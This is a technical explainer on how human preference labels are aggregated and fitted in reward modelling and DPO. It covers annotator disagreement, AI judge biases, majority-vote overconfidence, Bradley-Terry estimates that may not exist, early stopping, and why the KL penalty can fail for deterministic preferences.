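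Annotators should also agree strongly when one response is much better than the other, for instance when one answers the question and the other is gibberish. But pairing a stronger model with a weaker one doesn't guarantee an obvious winner on each prompt. *Whose Gold?* sorted MultiPref pairs into thirds by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. Experts and crowdworkers gave different majority verdicts on 48 per cent of pairs from closely matched models and on 51 per cent of pairs from the most unequal ones. A developer who wants clear-cut pairs therefore has to compare individual responses rather than models, as the Apertus team did by pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

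Filtering can make annotators appear to agree more than they did. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the dataset's original paper, describes collecting up to five annotations per sample and keeping the three that agreed most. The team also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The team then left samples with high disagreement out of the public release, which is why it has about 10,000 pairs rather than the 12,000 that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

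If five annotators each vote for A or B, at least three votes will be identical, so keeping only the three closest labels would make every pair look unanimous, even one that split three to two. The effect is weaker with HelpSteer2's five-point scores, but an analyst who saw only the retained annotations would still overestimate agreement.

*HPSv3* (2025), a model of preferences between images, used more labels per pair. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main dataset, and the team trained only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95 per cent. If this means the share of annotators who agreed, only unanimous pairs qualified, since even 18 votes out of 19 is 94.7 per cent. For any single pair, nine matching votes are compatible with a preference probability as low as 0.72, and 19 with one as low as 0.85. This is much stronger evidence of agreement than a single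 label, but it doesn't establish 99 per cent agreement.

Researchers sometimes filter their test data in a similar way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on the pairs that participants had marked "much better", because people often changed their minds about responses they had called "slightly better". This makes the test labels more reliable, but a model's accuracy on such pairs is little evidence of how it handles the weaker preferences left out.

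### AI judges

An AI judge can return the same label almost every time. How often it does so depends mainly on temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.

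Repeating a query to one judge is like asking one annotator the same question many times. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. At a temperature of 1, two runs give the same verdict 52 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0, the judge picks A on every run, so the observed frequency of A after a thousand queries is 1. Lowering the temperature removes the randomness without strengthening the judge's preference, and repeating the query doesn't measure what a second judge or a person would choose.

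*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates this run-to-run instability from systematic bias (such as favouring whichever response comes first), sensitivity to prompt wording, and disagreement between judges. A lower temperature addresses only the instability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how inconsistently two Qwen models treated the same pair at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Their instability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.16 on an easy set of pairs and from 0.38 to 0.42 on a hard set, and temperature made almost no difference to either.

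*Whose Gold?* shows how large these other effects can be. When the researcher swapped the order of the two responses, three open-weight models used as judges reversed their verdicts on 45, 25 and 24 per cent of pairs. When only the output format changed, from a structured object to a single token, one judge gave the same verdict on 47 per cent of 500 pairs. Of the verdicts that switched between the two responses, 146 went from A to B and three from B to A. The temperature and random seed were the same throughout, so the judge could have looked perfectly reliable if tested in only one format.

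AI judges also choose winners where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues ran a widely used judging prompt on MultiPref and found that the judge named a winner in 74 per cent of pairs with diverging preferences, about as often as in pairs with high agreement (73 per cent). It also named a winner in 43 per cent of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie. In HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner somewhat less often in diverging pairs (57 per cent) than in high-agreement pairs (65 per cent).

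Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily fix this. The models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with almost 80 per cent for the three students. But models that learned from similar data may share the same preferences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. The three judges in *Whose Gold?* often disagreed with human annotators even on pairs where swapping the order of the responses didn't change the verdict. On those pairs, they matched the crowdworkers' majority label only 47 to 54 per cent of the time and the experts' only 43 to 47 per cent.

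## What majority voting does to the strength of a preference

When several people label the same pair, developers usually train only on the majority label, so the size of the majority is lost from the data.

### From five votes to one label

Suppose five annotators compare the two explanations of the tides. Three choose the tilted-bowl explanation (A) and two choose the encyclopedic one (B), so the developer records A as chosen and B as rejected. A 5–0 vote for A would produce the same record. The loss on that record keeps falling as the reward gap between A and B grows, so training pushes towards a large gap just as hard after a 3–2 split as after a unanimous vote.

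If the developer keeps the votes separate, the pair enters the training data five times. After a 3–2 split, A is the chosen response in three records and B in two, so the best-fitting gap is the logit of 0.6, or 0.41. Taking the majority vote instead makes this gap infinite. A 5–0 vote has no dissenting records, so its best-fitting gap is infinite whether or not the developer takes the majority.

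Training a reward model on one pair also changes its scores for similar pairs. If annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.6 on each of thousands of similar pairs, a majority of five annotators will pick B on about 32 per cent of them by chance. Because these majority labels conflict, the learned gap between the scores of A and B stays finite, but it is still too large.

| Preference probability | Gap from separate votes | Chance that a majority of five picks A | Gap from majority labels |
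|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.991 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.99999 | 11.5 |

If 90% of people prefer one response, the majority of five votes will favor it about 99% of the time, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. Collecting more pairs doesn't correct this. If 60% prefer one response, single labels are noisy, but over many similar pairs they will split about 60 to 40, and a model that pools them can approach the right reward gap. Majority labels will split about 68 to 32 however many pairs the project collects.

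Cheng, Asi and Duchi (*How many labelers do you have?*, 2022) prove a general version of this result for logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model when a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. They assume that all annotators apply the same weights, with random errors, and that the features follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, fitting to each annotator's label separately recovers the true weights. Fitting to the majority vote of m annotators gives weights that point in the right direction but are too large, by a factor that grows roughly as √m.

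### Reward models trained both ways

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one model on majority labels and another on every annotator's label as a separate example. They tested the models on about 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

The table gives the average fitted probability for the response that the model itself scored higher. That probability can't fall below 0.5, so even a model with random scores would average somewhat above 0.5.

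| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| All pairs | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

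On MultiPref, the majority-trained model predicted equally strong preferences for diverging and agreed pairs. Its average predicted probability of 0.80 for diverging pairs is higher than the observed share for any such pair, which is at most 0.75 because at least one of the four annotators chose the other response. But no model can predict which pairs will happen to have a dissenting annotator, so the averages over all pairs are a fairer test of overconfidence.

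If a model's probabilities are right on average, the mean probability it assigns to the response it ranks higher should equal the share of annotators' choices it predicts correctly. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels averaged 0.76 but predicted only 66 per cent of choices correctly, while the model trained on all labels averaged 0.65 and predicted 65 per cent correctly. On HelpSteer2, the majority-trained model was overconfident by 4 percentage points and the other by 1. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures depend on how the scoring treats ties, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' prediction that majority labels exaggerate the strength of preferences and separate labels don't.

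Keeping every label made the models less confident overall, but no better at distinguishing pairs people agree on from pairs they disagree on. The MultiPref model trained on all labels still gave almost the same average probability to agreed pairs (0.67) and diverging ones (0.66).

Zhang and colleagues measured this failure with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a method correctly identifies the diverging pair when given one random diverging pair and one random high-agreement pair, so guessing scores 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, the method picks the pair with the smaller reward gap.

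None of the Bradley-Terry models reached 0.5 on either dataset, and neither did two large public reward models tested on MultiPref. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 0.494. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 0.400, which means it gave the diverging pair the larger gap 60 per cent of the time. A developer who treats a large reward gap as a sign of consensus would do slightly worse than chance with most of these models.

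The problem isn't specific to the Bradley-Terry model. For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained reward models to predict the annotators' helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 by minimising the squared error, which gives every response a finite target. When trained on aggregated scores, such a model still predicted an average difference of 0.83 points on pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, compared with 0.81 on pairs where they agreed and 0.41 on ties.

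### Too decisive, but not extreme

The same results are somewhat reassuring about runaway rewards. A probability of 0.79 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.3, and Skywork's average of 0.84 on agreed pairs corresponds to 1.7. A preference shared by 99 per cent of people would need a gap of 4.6. Although majority labels have no finite best-fitting gap for any single pair, explicit reward models trained in the usual way did not produce extreme gaps here, at least on average. Some pairs could still have extreme gaps, since a mean of 0.79 is possible even if more than half the pairs have a fitted probability of 0.99 and the rest are close to 0.5.

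The training procedure probably helped limit how far the gaps grew. Zhang and colleagues trained for at most ten passes through the data, checked each model every quarter of a pass and kept the version that performed best. The table also describes pairs the models hadn't seen, and a model can be much more certain about its training pairs. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary reward model training did with early stopping, not what the loss would do if training continued indefinitely.

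The value 0.79 is not necessarily too low for the agreed pairs either. Four matching labels are compatible with a preference probability slightly below one half, and this group also includes pairs that some annotators called a tie.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

An ordinary reward model gives each response one number, so it can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half hate. Zhang and colleagues built a distributional reward model, which treats annotators' rewards for each response as normally distributed and predicts their mean μ and standard deviation σ.

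The difference between the rewards of A and B then also has a normal distribution, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B).

The correlation ρ allows for annotators who judge similar responses alike. During training, ρ depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The corresponding negative ranges count as slight and significant preferences for B. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who would give that label. Training reduces the KL divergence between these predictions and the actual distribution of labels.

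For example, suppose the two responses in a pair have equal means. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90 per cent of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20 per cent will call a tie and 45 per cent will have a significant preference, split evenly between A and B. A Bradley-Terry model would give A a 0.5 probability of being preferred in both cases.

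To find diverging pairs, the researchers took the distance between the two means and subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result suggests disagreement. On MultiPref, this method had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the majority-trained Bradley-Terry model, and both were 66 per cent accurate at picking the preferred response. On HelpSteer2, its AUROC was 0.10 higher than the Bradley-Terry model's. A different distributional model, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, did better on HelpSteer2, with an AUROC of 0.65.

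A detector with an AUROC of 0.62 is still weak, and part of the gain comes from a baseline that was worse than guessing. Reversing the rule for Nemotron, so that a larger gap signals disagreement, would have given an AUROC of 0.60. Nobody would have known to reverse it without seeing the results, but the comparison suggests that the improvement is modest.

The detector may be more useful for finding the most divisive cases than for sorting every pair. Zhang and colleagues used the score-predicting model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores responses to real user requests, and then read the 50 ranked most divisive. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and another eight were underspecified. The judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases. The researchers didn't report how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark,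 so the result doesn't give the detector's error rate.

### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Several papers from 2026 argue that aggregation is harmful mainly because it hides information. Chua and colleagues use the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If slightly more annotators favour 1957, majority voting marks 1963 as the rejected response, just as it would a wrong date.

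In their study of 107 prompts, choosing one winner per prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. But at least two of the three participants accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so A's lead may partly reflect how the researchers broke ties. They also didn't train a reward model, and Bradley-Terry training ranks responses rather than keeping only the top one. Still, the study shows that a losing response can have nearly as much support as the winner, which a binary label can't record.

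*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that a text classifier trained on majority labels was overconfident on posts where annotators disagreed about whether the content was hateful or merely offensive. The paper hypothesizes that reward models have the same problem. The MultiPref results support this, since the model trained on majority labels was confident about pairs that divided annotators and overconfident overall.

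Keeping separate votes wouldn't answer every objection to majority voting. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also objects to averaging, because both methods leave some users with a model that suits other people. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. The paper proposes learning individual preferences, which requires knowing who gave each label.

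### The case for majority labels

Majority voting removes many annotator mistakes. If one response is correct and each annotator independently picks it 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five picks it 94 per cent of the time. The 4–1 votes in such a dataset reflect carelessness, so a developer has little reason to preserve the reward gap of 1.4 that a 4–1 split implies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* concedes that, with three annotators per post, it can't distinguish a 2–1 split over values from one person's misreading.

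Majority labels are also more robust when the statistical model is wrong. Cheng and colleagues show that separate labels are more efficient if the model describes the annotators correctly. If it doesn't, adding annotators per example stops improving the direction of the weights estimated from separate labels. This direction determines which response ranks higher. With majority labels, the estimate keeps improving, though slowly. In their experiments, separate labels led to fewer classification errors. Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage with Bradley-Terry models. Their majority-trained models were 1.5 percentage points more accurate on MultiPref and 0.5 points more accurate on HelpSteer2, but these differences are too small to mean much.

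If 60 per cent of users prefer A and a single policy can't tell users apart, always giving A satisfies 60 per cent of them, while giving A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time satisfies only 52 per cent on average. Training on separate votes doesn't necessarily keep B common in the policy's outputs anyway, because at a β of 0.1 even a 60 per cent preference makes the policy strongly favour A.

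To always choose A, however, a model only has to rank A above B, and exaggerating the gap between them doesn't help. In RLHF, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. For preference probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, a five-person majority roughly doubles the gap, so a developer who knows this can largely compensate by raising β. But no value of β can recover the minority votes, and a developer sometimes needs them. For example, a developer might want a model to refuse a request if even one annotator in five considers it unsafe, but can't tell from a majority label whether anyone did.

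## When the best-fitting reward gap is infinite

In the training data, a pair with a single label looks the same as a pair with a majority label, because both show one winning response and no dissent. No finite reward gap minimises the logistic loss for such a pair.

Suppose n annotators label a pair and k of them choose A. At a reward gap of d, the total loss is

k log(1 + e^(−d)) + (n − k) log(1 + e^d).

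If each response won at least once, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the logit of the observed frequency. If all n annotators choose A, the second term vanishes and the first keeps falling as the gap grows, without ever reaching zero. The loss for a single label is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Because no finite gap minimizes the loss, statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist.

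The chance that n independent labels all agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of seeing both outcomes requires 7 labels when p is 0.6, 29 when p is 0.9 and 299 when p is 0.99.

A single pair with too few labels can distort the fitted rewards even when the rest of the dataset is good. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second a thousand times, enough to estimate that gap accurately, but compare the first with the third only once. The first response wins that one comparison with probability 0.73, in which case the fitted gap between the two is plus infinity. If it loses, the fitted gap is minus infinity, and a policy trained on these rewards will choose the third response over the best one.

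Zhu and colleagues prove that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, they construct a case in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards do arbitrarily badly on new comparisons. One pair in this case is so rare that it appears about once on average, however large the dataset. If each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the dataset grows, the fitted rewards approach the true ones. Preference datasets for language models mostly grow by adding new pairs, so they are closer to the constructed case.

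### When a whole set of rewards is finite

With more than two responses, a pair can have unanimous labels and still have a finite best-fitting gap. Lester Ford found the exact condition in 1957, as Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2000). The best-fitting rewards are all finite if and only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group won at least one comparison against the other.

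Ford's condition is easier to check using a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition as a requirement that this graph be strongly connected, which means that you can get from any response to any other by following arrows.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group won every comparison against the rest. Adding the same positive number to all of that group's rewards leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and moves its rewards further above the others, in agreement with the labels. The loss keeps falling as the number grows, so no finite rewards minimize it.

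The condition is also sufficient. In a strongly connected graph, any two responses lie on a loop of wins, and the gaps around a loop must add up to zero. As one gap on the loop grows, at least one other must become increasingly negative, and the loss on that label grows without limit. The best-fitting gaps are therefore finite.

| Labels, one of each | Best-fitting rewards | Fitted probability of the labels |
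|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A infinitely above B | 1 |
| A beats B, B beats C | A infinitely above B, B infinitely above C | 1 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | All three equal | 0.5 |
| The same cycle, and A beats D | A, B and C equal, D infinitely below | 0.5 in the cycle, 1 for A over D |

In the cycle, the three gaps add up to zero and the total loss is lowest when they are equal, so each must be zero. If a thousand annotators labelled each pair and all agreed, the best fit would still be three equal rewards. Deterministic labels therefore produce infinite gaps only when they put the responses in a consistent order. The cycle avoids infinite gaps, but the fitted model gives each preference a probability of one half even when the annotators are unanimous.

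A single dissenting label can also make several gaps finite. Suppose 99 annotators prefer A to B, another 99 prefer B to C, and one prefers C to A. Nobody has chosen B over A, but the last vote completes a cycle of preferences, so the best-fitting gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 4.6.

Comparisons that link all the responses don't guarantee a finite estimate. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing which responses won. As the number of labels on every compared pair grows, each pair eventually shows both outcomes. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves that the probability of a finite estimate then tends to 1 if the comparisons link all the responses.

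Typical preference data fail Ford's condition on every prompt. A prompt with two responses and one label has only one arrow. A longer ranking, as in InstructGPT's data, has more arrows, but one annotator's arrows all follow the same order. If each response had its own freely adjustable reward, every best-fitting gap in such a dataset would be infinite.

### Rewards that share parameters

A reward model doesn't store a separate reward for each response. In the usual design, which Hong, Lee and colleagues describe in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), a language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, h. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With w for the list of weights, the reward gap is

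r(A) − r(B) = w · (h(A) − h(B)).

Fitting the final layer is therefore ordinary logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected responses. In 1984, Albert and Anderson worked out the conditions under which such a regression has finite best-fitting weights, and Butler and Whelan apply their theory to paired comparisons. If some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly, the data are separable and every gap can grow without limit. If no setting does that, but one ranks some pairs correctly and leaves the others tied, only some of the gaps are infinite. This happens when a fourth response is added to the cycle in the table. In all other cases the best-fitting weights are finite.

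Sharing parameters across pairs can keep the best-fitting gaps finite even when each pair has only one label. If a reward model's only input is which of two responses is longer, and the longer one wins 60 of 100 comparisons on different prompts, the model cannot rank all 100 pairs correctly with any weight on length. The best-fitting gap is 0.41.

This protection disappears as the model gains features. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that n training examples are always separable if their feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The weights can then give each of the n pairs any reward gap, regardless of its label, so the data would be separable even if annotators had chosen at random.

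A large language model has far more parameters than there are pairs in its preference data. Fisch and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward gap is also infinite under DPO when no two pairs share a response. The final layer of a reward model has only a few thousand weights, so it might not separate 80,000 pairs by itself. But training usually also changes the rest of the network, including the features that the final layer receives.

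No network can separate a dataset that contains the same pair with opposite labels, because the pair's reward gap can't be both positive and negative. Only these contradictory labels guarantee a finite best-fitting gap however large the network is, and majority voting removes them.

### How fast a gap grows

Training doesn't reach an infinite gap because its progress slows as the gap widens. For a single pair with one label, the slope of the loss at a gap of d has size 1/(1 + e^d). Suppose the gap starts at zero and grows at exactly this rate, which is what gradient descent does to a single adjustable number if its steps are very small. Then

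(1 + e^d) × (change in d) = (change in t),

and adding up the changes from the start gives

d + e^d = t + 1.

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each step relative to the slope).

| Reward gap | Fitted probability | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 103 |
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 152 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 1,005 |
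| 10.0 | 0.99995 | 22,035 |

Reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5, and a gap of 20 would take 485 million units of time. Once the gap is large, doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps adds only about 0.7 to it.

This calculation does not depend on the preference probability. After equally long training, one person's vote on a pair that splits the public evenly produces the same gap as one person's vote on a pair that everyone agrees about. A fitted probability of 0.99 would mean only that the developer stopped training at time 103.

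Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, makes the best-fitting gap finite but no more meaningful, because the gap's size depends on the strength of the penalty. If the penalty on a single gap is λd²/2, where λ sets its strength, the loss is lowest where λd = 1/(1 + e^d). For the same single label, a λ of 0.1 gives a gap of 1.6 and a fitted probability of 0.84, while a λ of 0.001 gives a gap of 5.2 and a probability of 0.995.

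In a real network, gaps also grow at different speeds for reasons unrelated to agreement. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of an update depends on the model's error and on the distance between its representations of the two responses, h(A) and h(B). Among pairs on which a reward model was about equally wrong, they found larger updates for pairs with more distant representations. A refusal and a compliant answer tend to be far apart, while two programs that differ by one bug are close together, even if every programmer would choose the same one.

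If training changes only the final layer and uses only one pair, the gap grows at a rate proportional to the square of the distance between the pair's representations. A pair whose representations are three times as far apart would reach each gap in the table nine times as fast. After the same amount of training, its gap would be about 2.2 larger, which is the difference in gap between an even split and 90 per cent agreement.

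Xie and colleagues corrected for the distance by giving close pairs more weight in the loss. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in four combinations of model and dataset. This supports their diagnosis, but it shows an effect on how responses are ranked, not on whether the fitted probabilities are accurate.

A network can also widen a reward gap by enlarging its internal representations instead of its final weights. Hong and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training makes the sizes of these representations vary too much, and they attribute most of a reward model's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses to this variation. A penalty on extreme rewards reduced the variation and made their models more robust. But when Xie and colleagues added the same penalty to one of their own models, its average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 72.2 per cent.

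### Many pairs at once

When a model fits many separable pairs together, all the gaps grow, but the proportions between them settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models, such as a final layer on top of fixed features. They assume that the data are separable, that the loss has an exponential tail (as the logistic loss does) and that gradient descent uses a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate, with no weight decay. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

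w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. Its direction is called the maximum-margin direction because, among weight vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t.

The pairs with the smallest gaps determine this direction. A pair's influence on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−d), where d is its gap, so late in training a pair with a gap of 10 has less than 1 per cent of the influence of a pair with a gap of 5. The weight updates then come almost entirely from the pairs with the smallest gaps, and over time these updates outweigh all the earlier ones.

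In the limit, the smallest gaps grow as log t and every other gap grows as a fixed multiple of log t. The multiple depends on where the pairs lie in the model's feature space. Two separable datasets with the same features and winners produce the same multiples, even if one records near-unanimous preferences and the other single annotators' opinions on divisive questions.

Actual training stops long before this limit. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the approach to the maximum-margin direction as extremely slow, with an error that shrinks only as 1/log t. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, found a different direction. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues prove the result only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer. The growth of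 the gaps is more general than the convergence to a particular direction, because the logistic loss on a pair can approach zero only if its gap approaches infinity.

### Stopping before the gaps lose their meaning

Reward models in use have finite gaps largely because developers don't train them to convergence. Azar and colleagues make this point about RLHF, where a reward model must underfit its data to be usable.

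Models that share parameters learn common patterns before the peculiarities of single pairs. Their reward gaps therefore reflect more than training time, and the benefit of underfitting is not just luck. Suppose 100 training pairs share one feature, and annotators choose the response that has it in 60 of them. Each pair also has an equally large feature of its own. The shared weight changes fastest at first, because all 100 pairs act on it, and it settles near 0.41, the correct gap for 60 per cent agreement.

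If training continues, the model uses the individual features to fit all 100 labels, including the 40 that go against the pattern. All the training gaps then grow, and the shared weight grows with them, to about a fifth of their size. By the time the training gaps reach 11, the model's gap for a new pair with the shared feature is more than 2, so it predicts about 90 per cent agreement when the true rate is 60 per cent.

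Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for labels that follow a logistic model, with normally distributed features and at least as many features as examples. If gradient descent stops at the best time, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. Running it to convergence leaves the probabilities wrong by at least a fixed amount and makes the expected loss on new examples unbounded. The best stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so in practice a developer has to judge it from held-out data.

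Stopping early has much the same effect as weight decay. For a broad class of problems, Wu and colleagues match each stopping time with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The two resulting weight vectors differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Two reward models trained on the same labels could therefore have quite different reward gaps, depending on which method and setting their developers chose.

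One argument for training longer comes from Soudry and colleagues, who trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epoch 50 and the end, its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because it made fewer mistakes but was far more confident about those that remained. They advise developers to use the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop. That is reasonable if a model only has to pick the better response. But the next stage of RLHF also weighs the size of a reward model's gap against the KL penalty, so a rising loss matters there.

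Extra epochs quickly damage reward models. Zhu and colleagues note that the InstructGPT team had already seen test loss rise after one epoch in its 2022 work. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes reward models that memorised so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere instead trained in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on 350,000 better ones. Even its gold-standard pairs were labelled 0.999, for which the best-fitting reward gap is finite, at 6.9.

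Growing reward gaps can't fully explain such a collapse. Doubling every gap could raise the test loss, but the model would still rank every pair in the same order. A model that becomes less accurate must also have learned something misleading about particular pairs.

Direct measurements of reward gaps from epoch to epoch are scarce, but Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a model's confidence in a pair depends on having trained on it. They used almost 195,000 pairs from PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on 25 subsets, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They compared the average probability that the models gave the human label when they had trained on the pair with the average when they had not. For most pairs, the models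 gave the human label a high probability when they had trained on the pair.

Verhoeven and colleagues also looked at the human margin, the difference between the scores people gave the two responses. The fitted probability rose steadily with this margin for pairs in the training data, but for held-out pairs the margin made little difference except at the extremes. They conclude that the models memorise easy pairs, where widening a reward gap that already has the right sign safely lowers the loss.

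This complicates the calculation for a single pair, in which preference strength has no effect. In PRISM, the training loss used the human margins, which built in some of the relationship. In Community Alignment, the loss did not use them, and the researchers estimated the margins from other people's annotations of the same responses, yet the pattern was similar. Gaps on training pairs can therefore carry some information about how strongly people felt. However, the policy earns its rewards on newly generated responses, where the size of the gap was much less informative.

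## Why the KL penalty stops restraining DPO, and what IPO changes

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy close to its reference policy, but it can do so only if the reward gap between responses is finite. Developers usually keep the gap finite by stopping reward model training early, but DPO has no separate reward model. Azar and colleagues argued that deterministic or nearly deterministic preferences can therefore leave DPO without an effective penalty, and they proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a replacement.

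### The argument

They start from one objective that covers several training methods. The policy π produces a response y, and a second distribution, μ, produces an opponent y′. A function Ψ (psi), which can be any function that never decreases, sets the value of each preference probability:

maximise (average of Ψ(probability that people prefer y to y′)) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The argument about DPO then has four steps:

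1. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and Ψ is the logit, this objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. The average logit of y is its reward minus the average reward of its opponents, and subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing.
2. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(average Ψ/β).
3. The logit of 1 is infinite.
4. So if everyone prefers A to B, the best policy never produces B, whatever the value of β.

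Step 1 doesn't strictly apply when p is 1, because no finite rewards produce that probability. The DPO loss leads to the same conclusion directly, though. Let h be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios,

h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)),

so that the implicit reward gap is βh. For a pair with no dissenting label, the best-fitting gap is infinite at any β, and the DPO loss contains no separate KL term that would limit it. As Fisch and colleagues put it, β can limit how fast training approaches this degenerate solution but can't change the destination.

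### Nearly certain is very different from certain

Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty gets weaker and weaker as preferences become more deterministic. How much weaker? Suppose there are only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The best policy's log-odds of A over B are then logit(p)/β. With a strong penalty, β = 10, this gives:

| People who prefer A | Policy's probability of A |
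|---|---|
| 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 67% |
| All but one of 8 billion | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

The penalty weakens slowly as real agreement among people increases. For the policy to choose A 99 per cent of the time, the odds that people prefer A would have to be about 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1, far higher than any human population could produce. But an observed frequency of exactly 1 removes the penalty altogether, and this always happens when a pair has only one label. The argument is therefore much more worrying for pairs that one person labelled than for pairs that nearly everyone agrees about.

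A β of 10 is a hundred times the default in the DPO paper. At that default, even a 60 per cent preference makes the policy strongly favour A, but only because the developer chose a weak penalty, and a larger β would strengthen it. When the observed frequency is 1, no choice of β would change the best policy.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that raising β moves the best DPO policy towards the reference policy if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that the best DPO policy doesn't depend on the reference policy when each prompt has two responses and one label.

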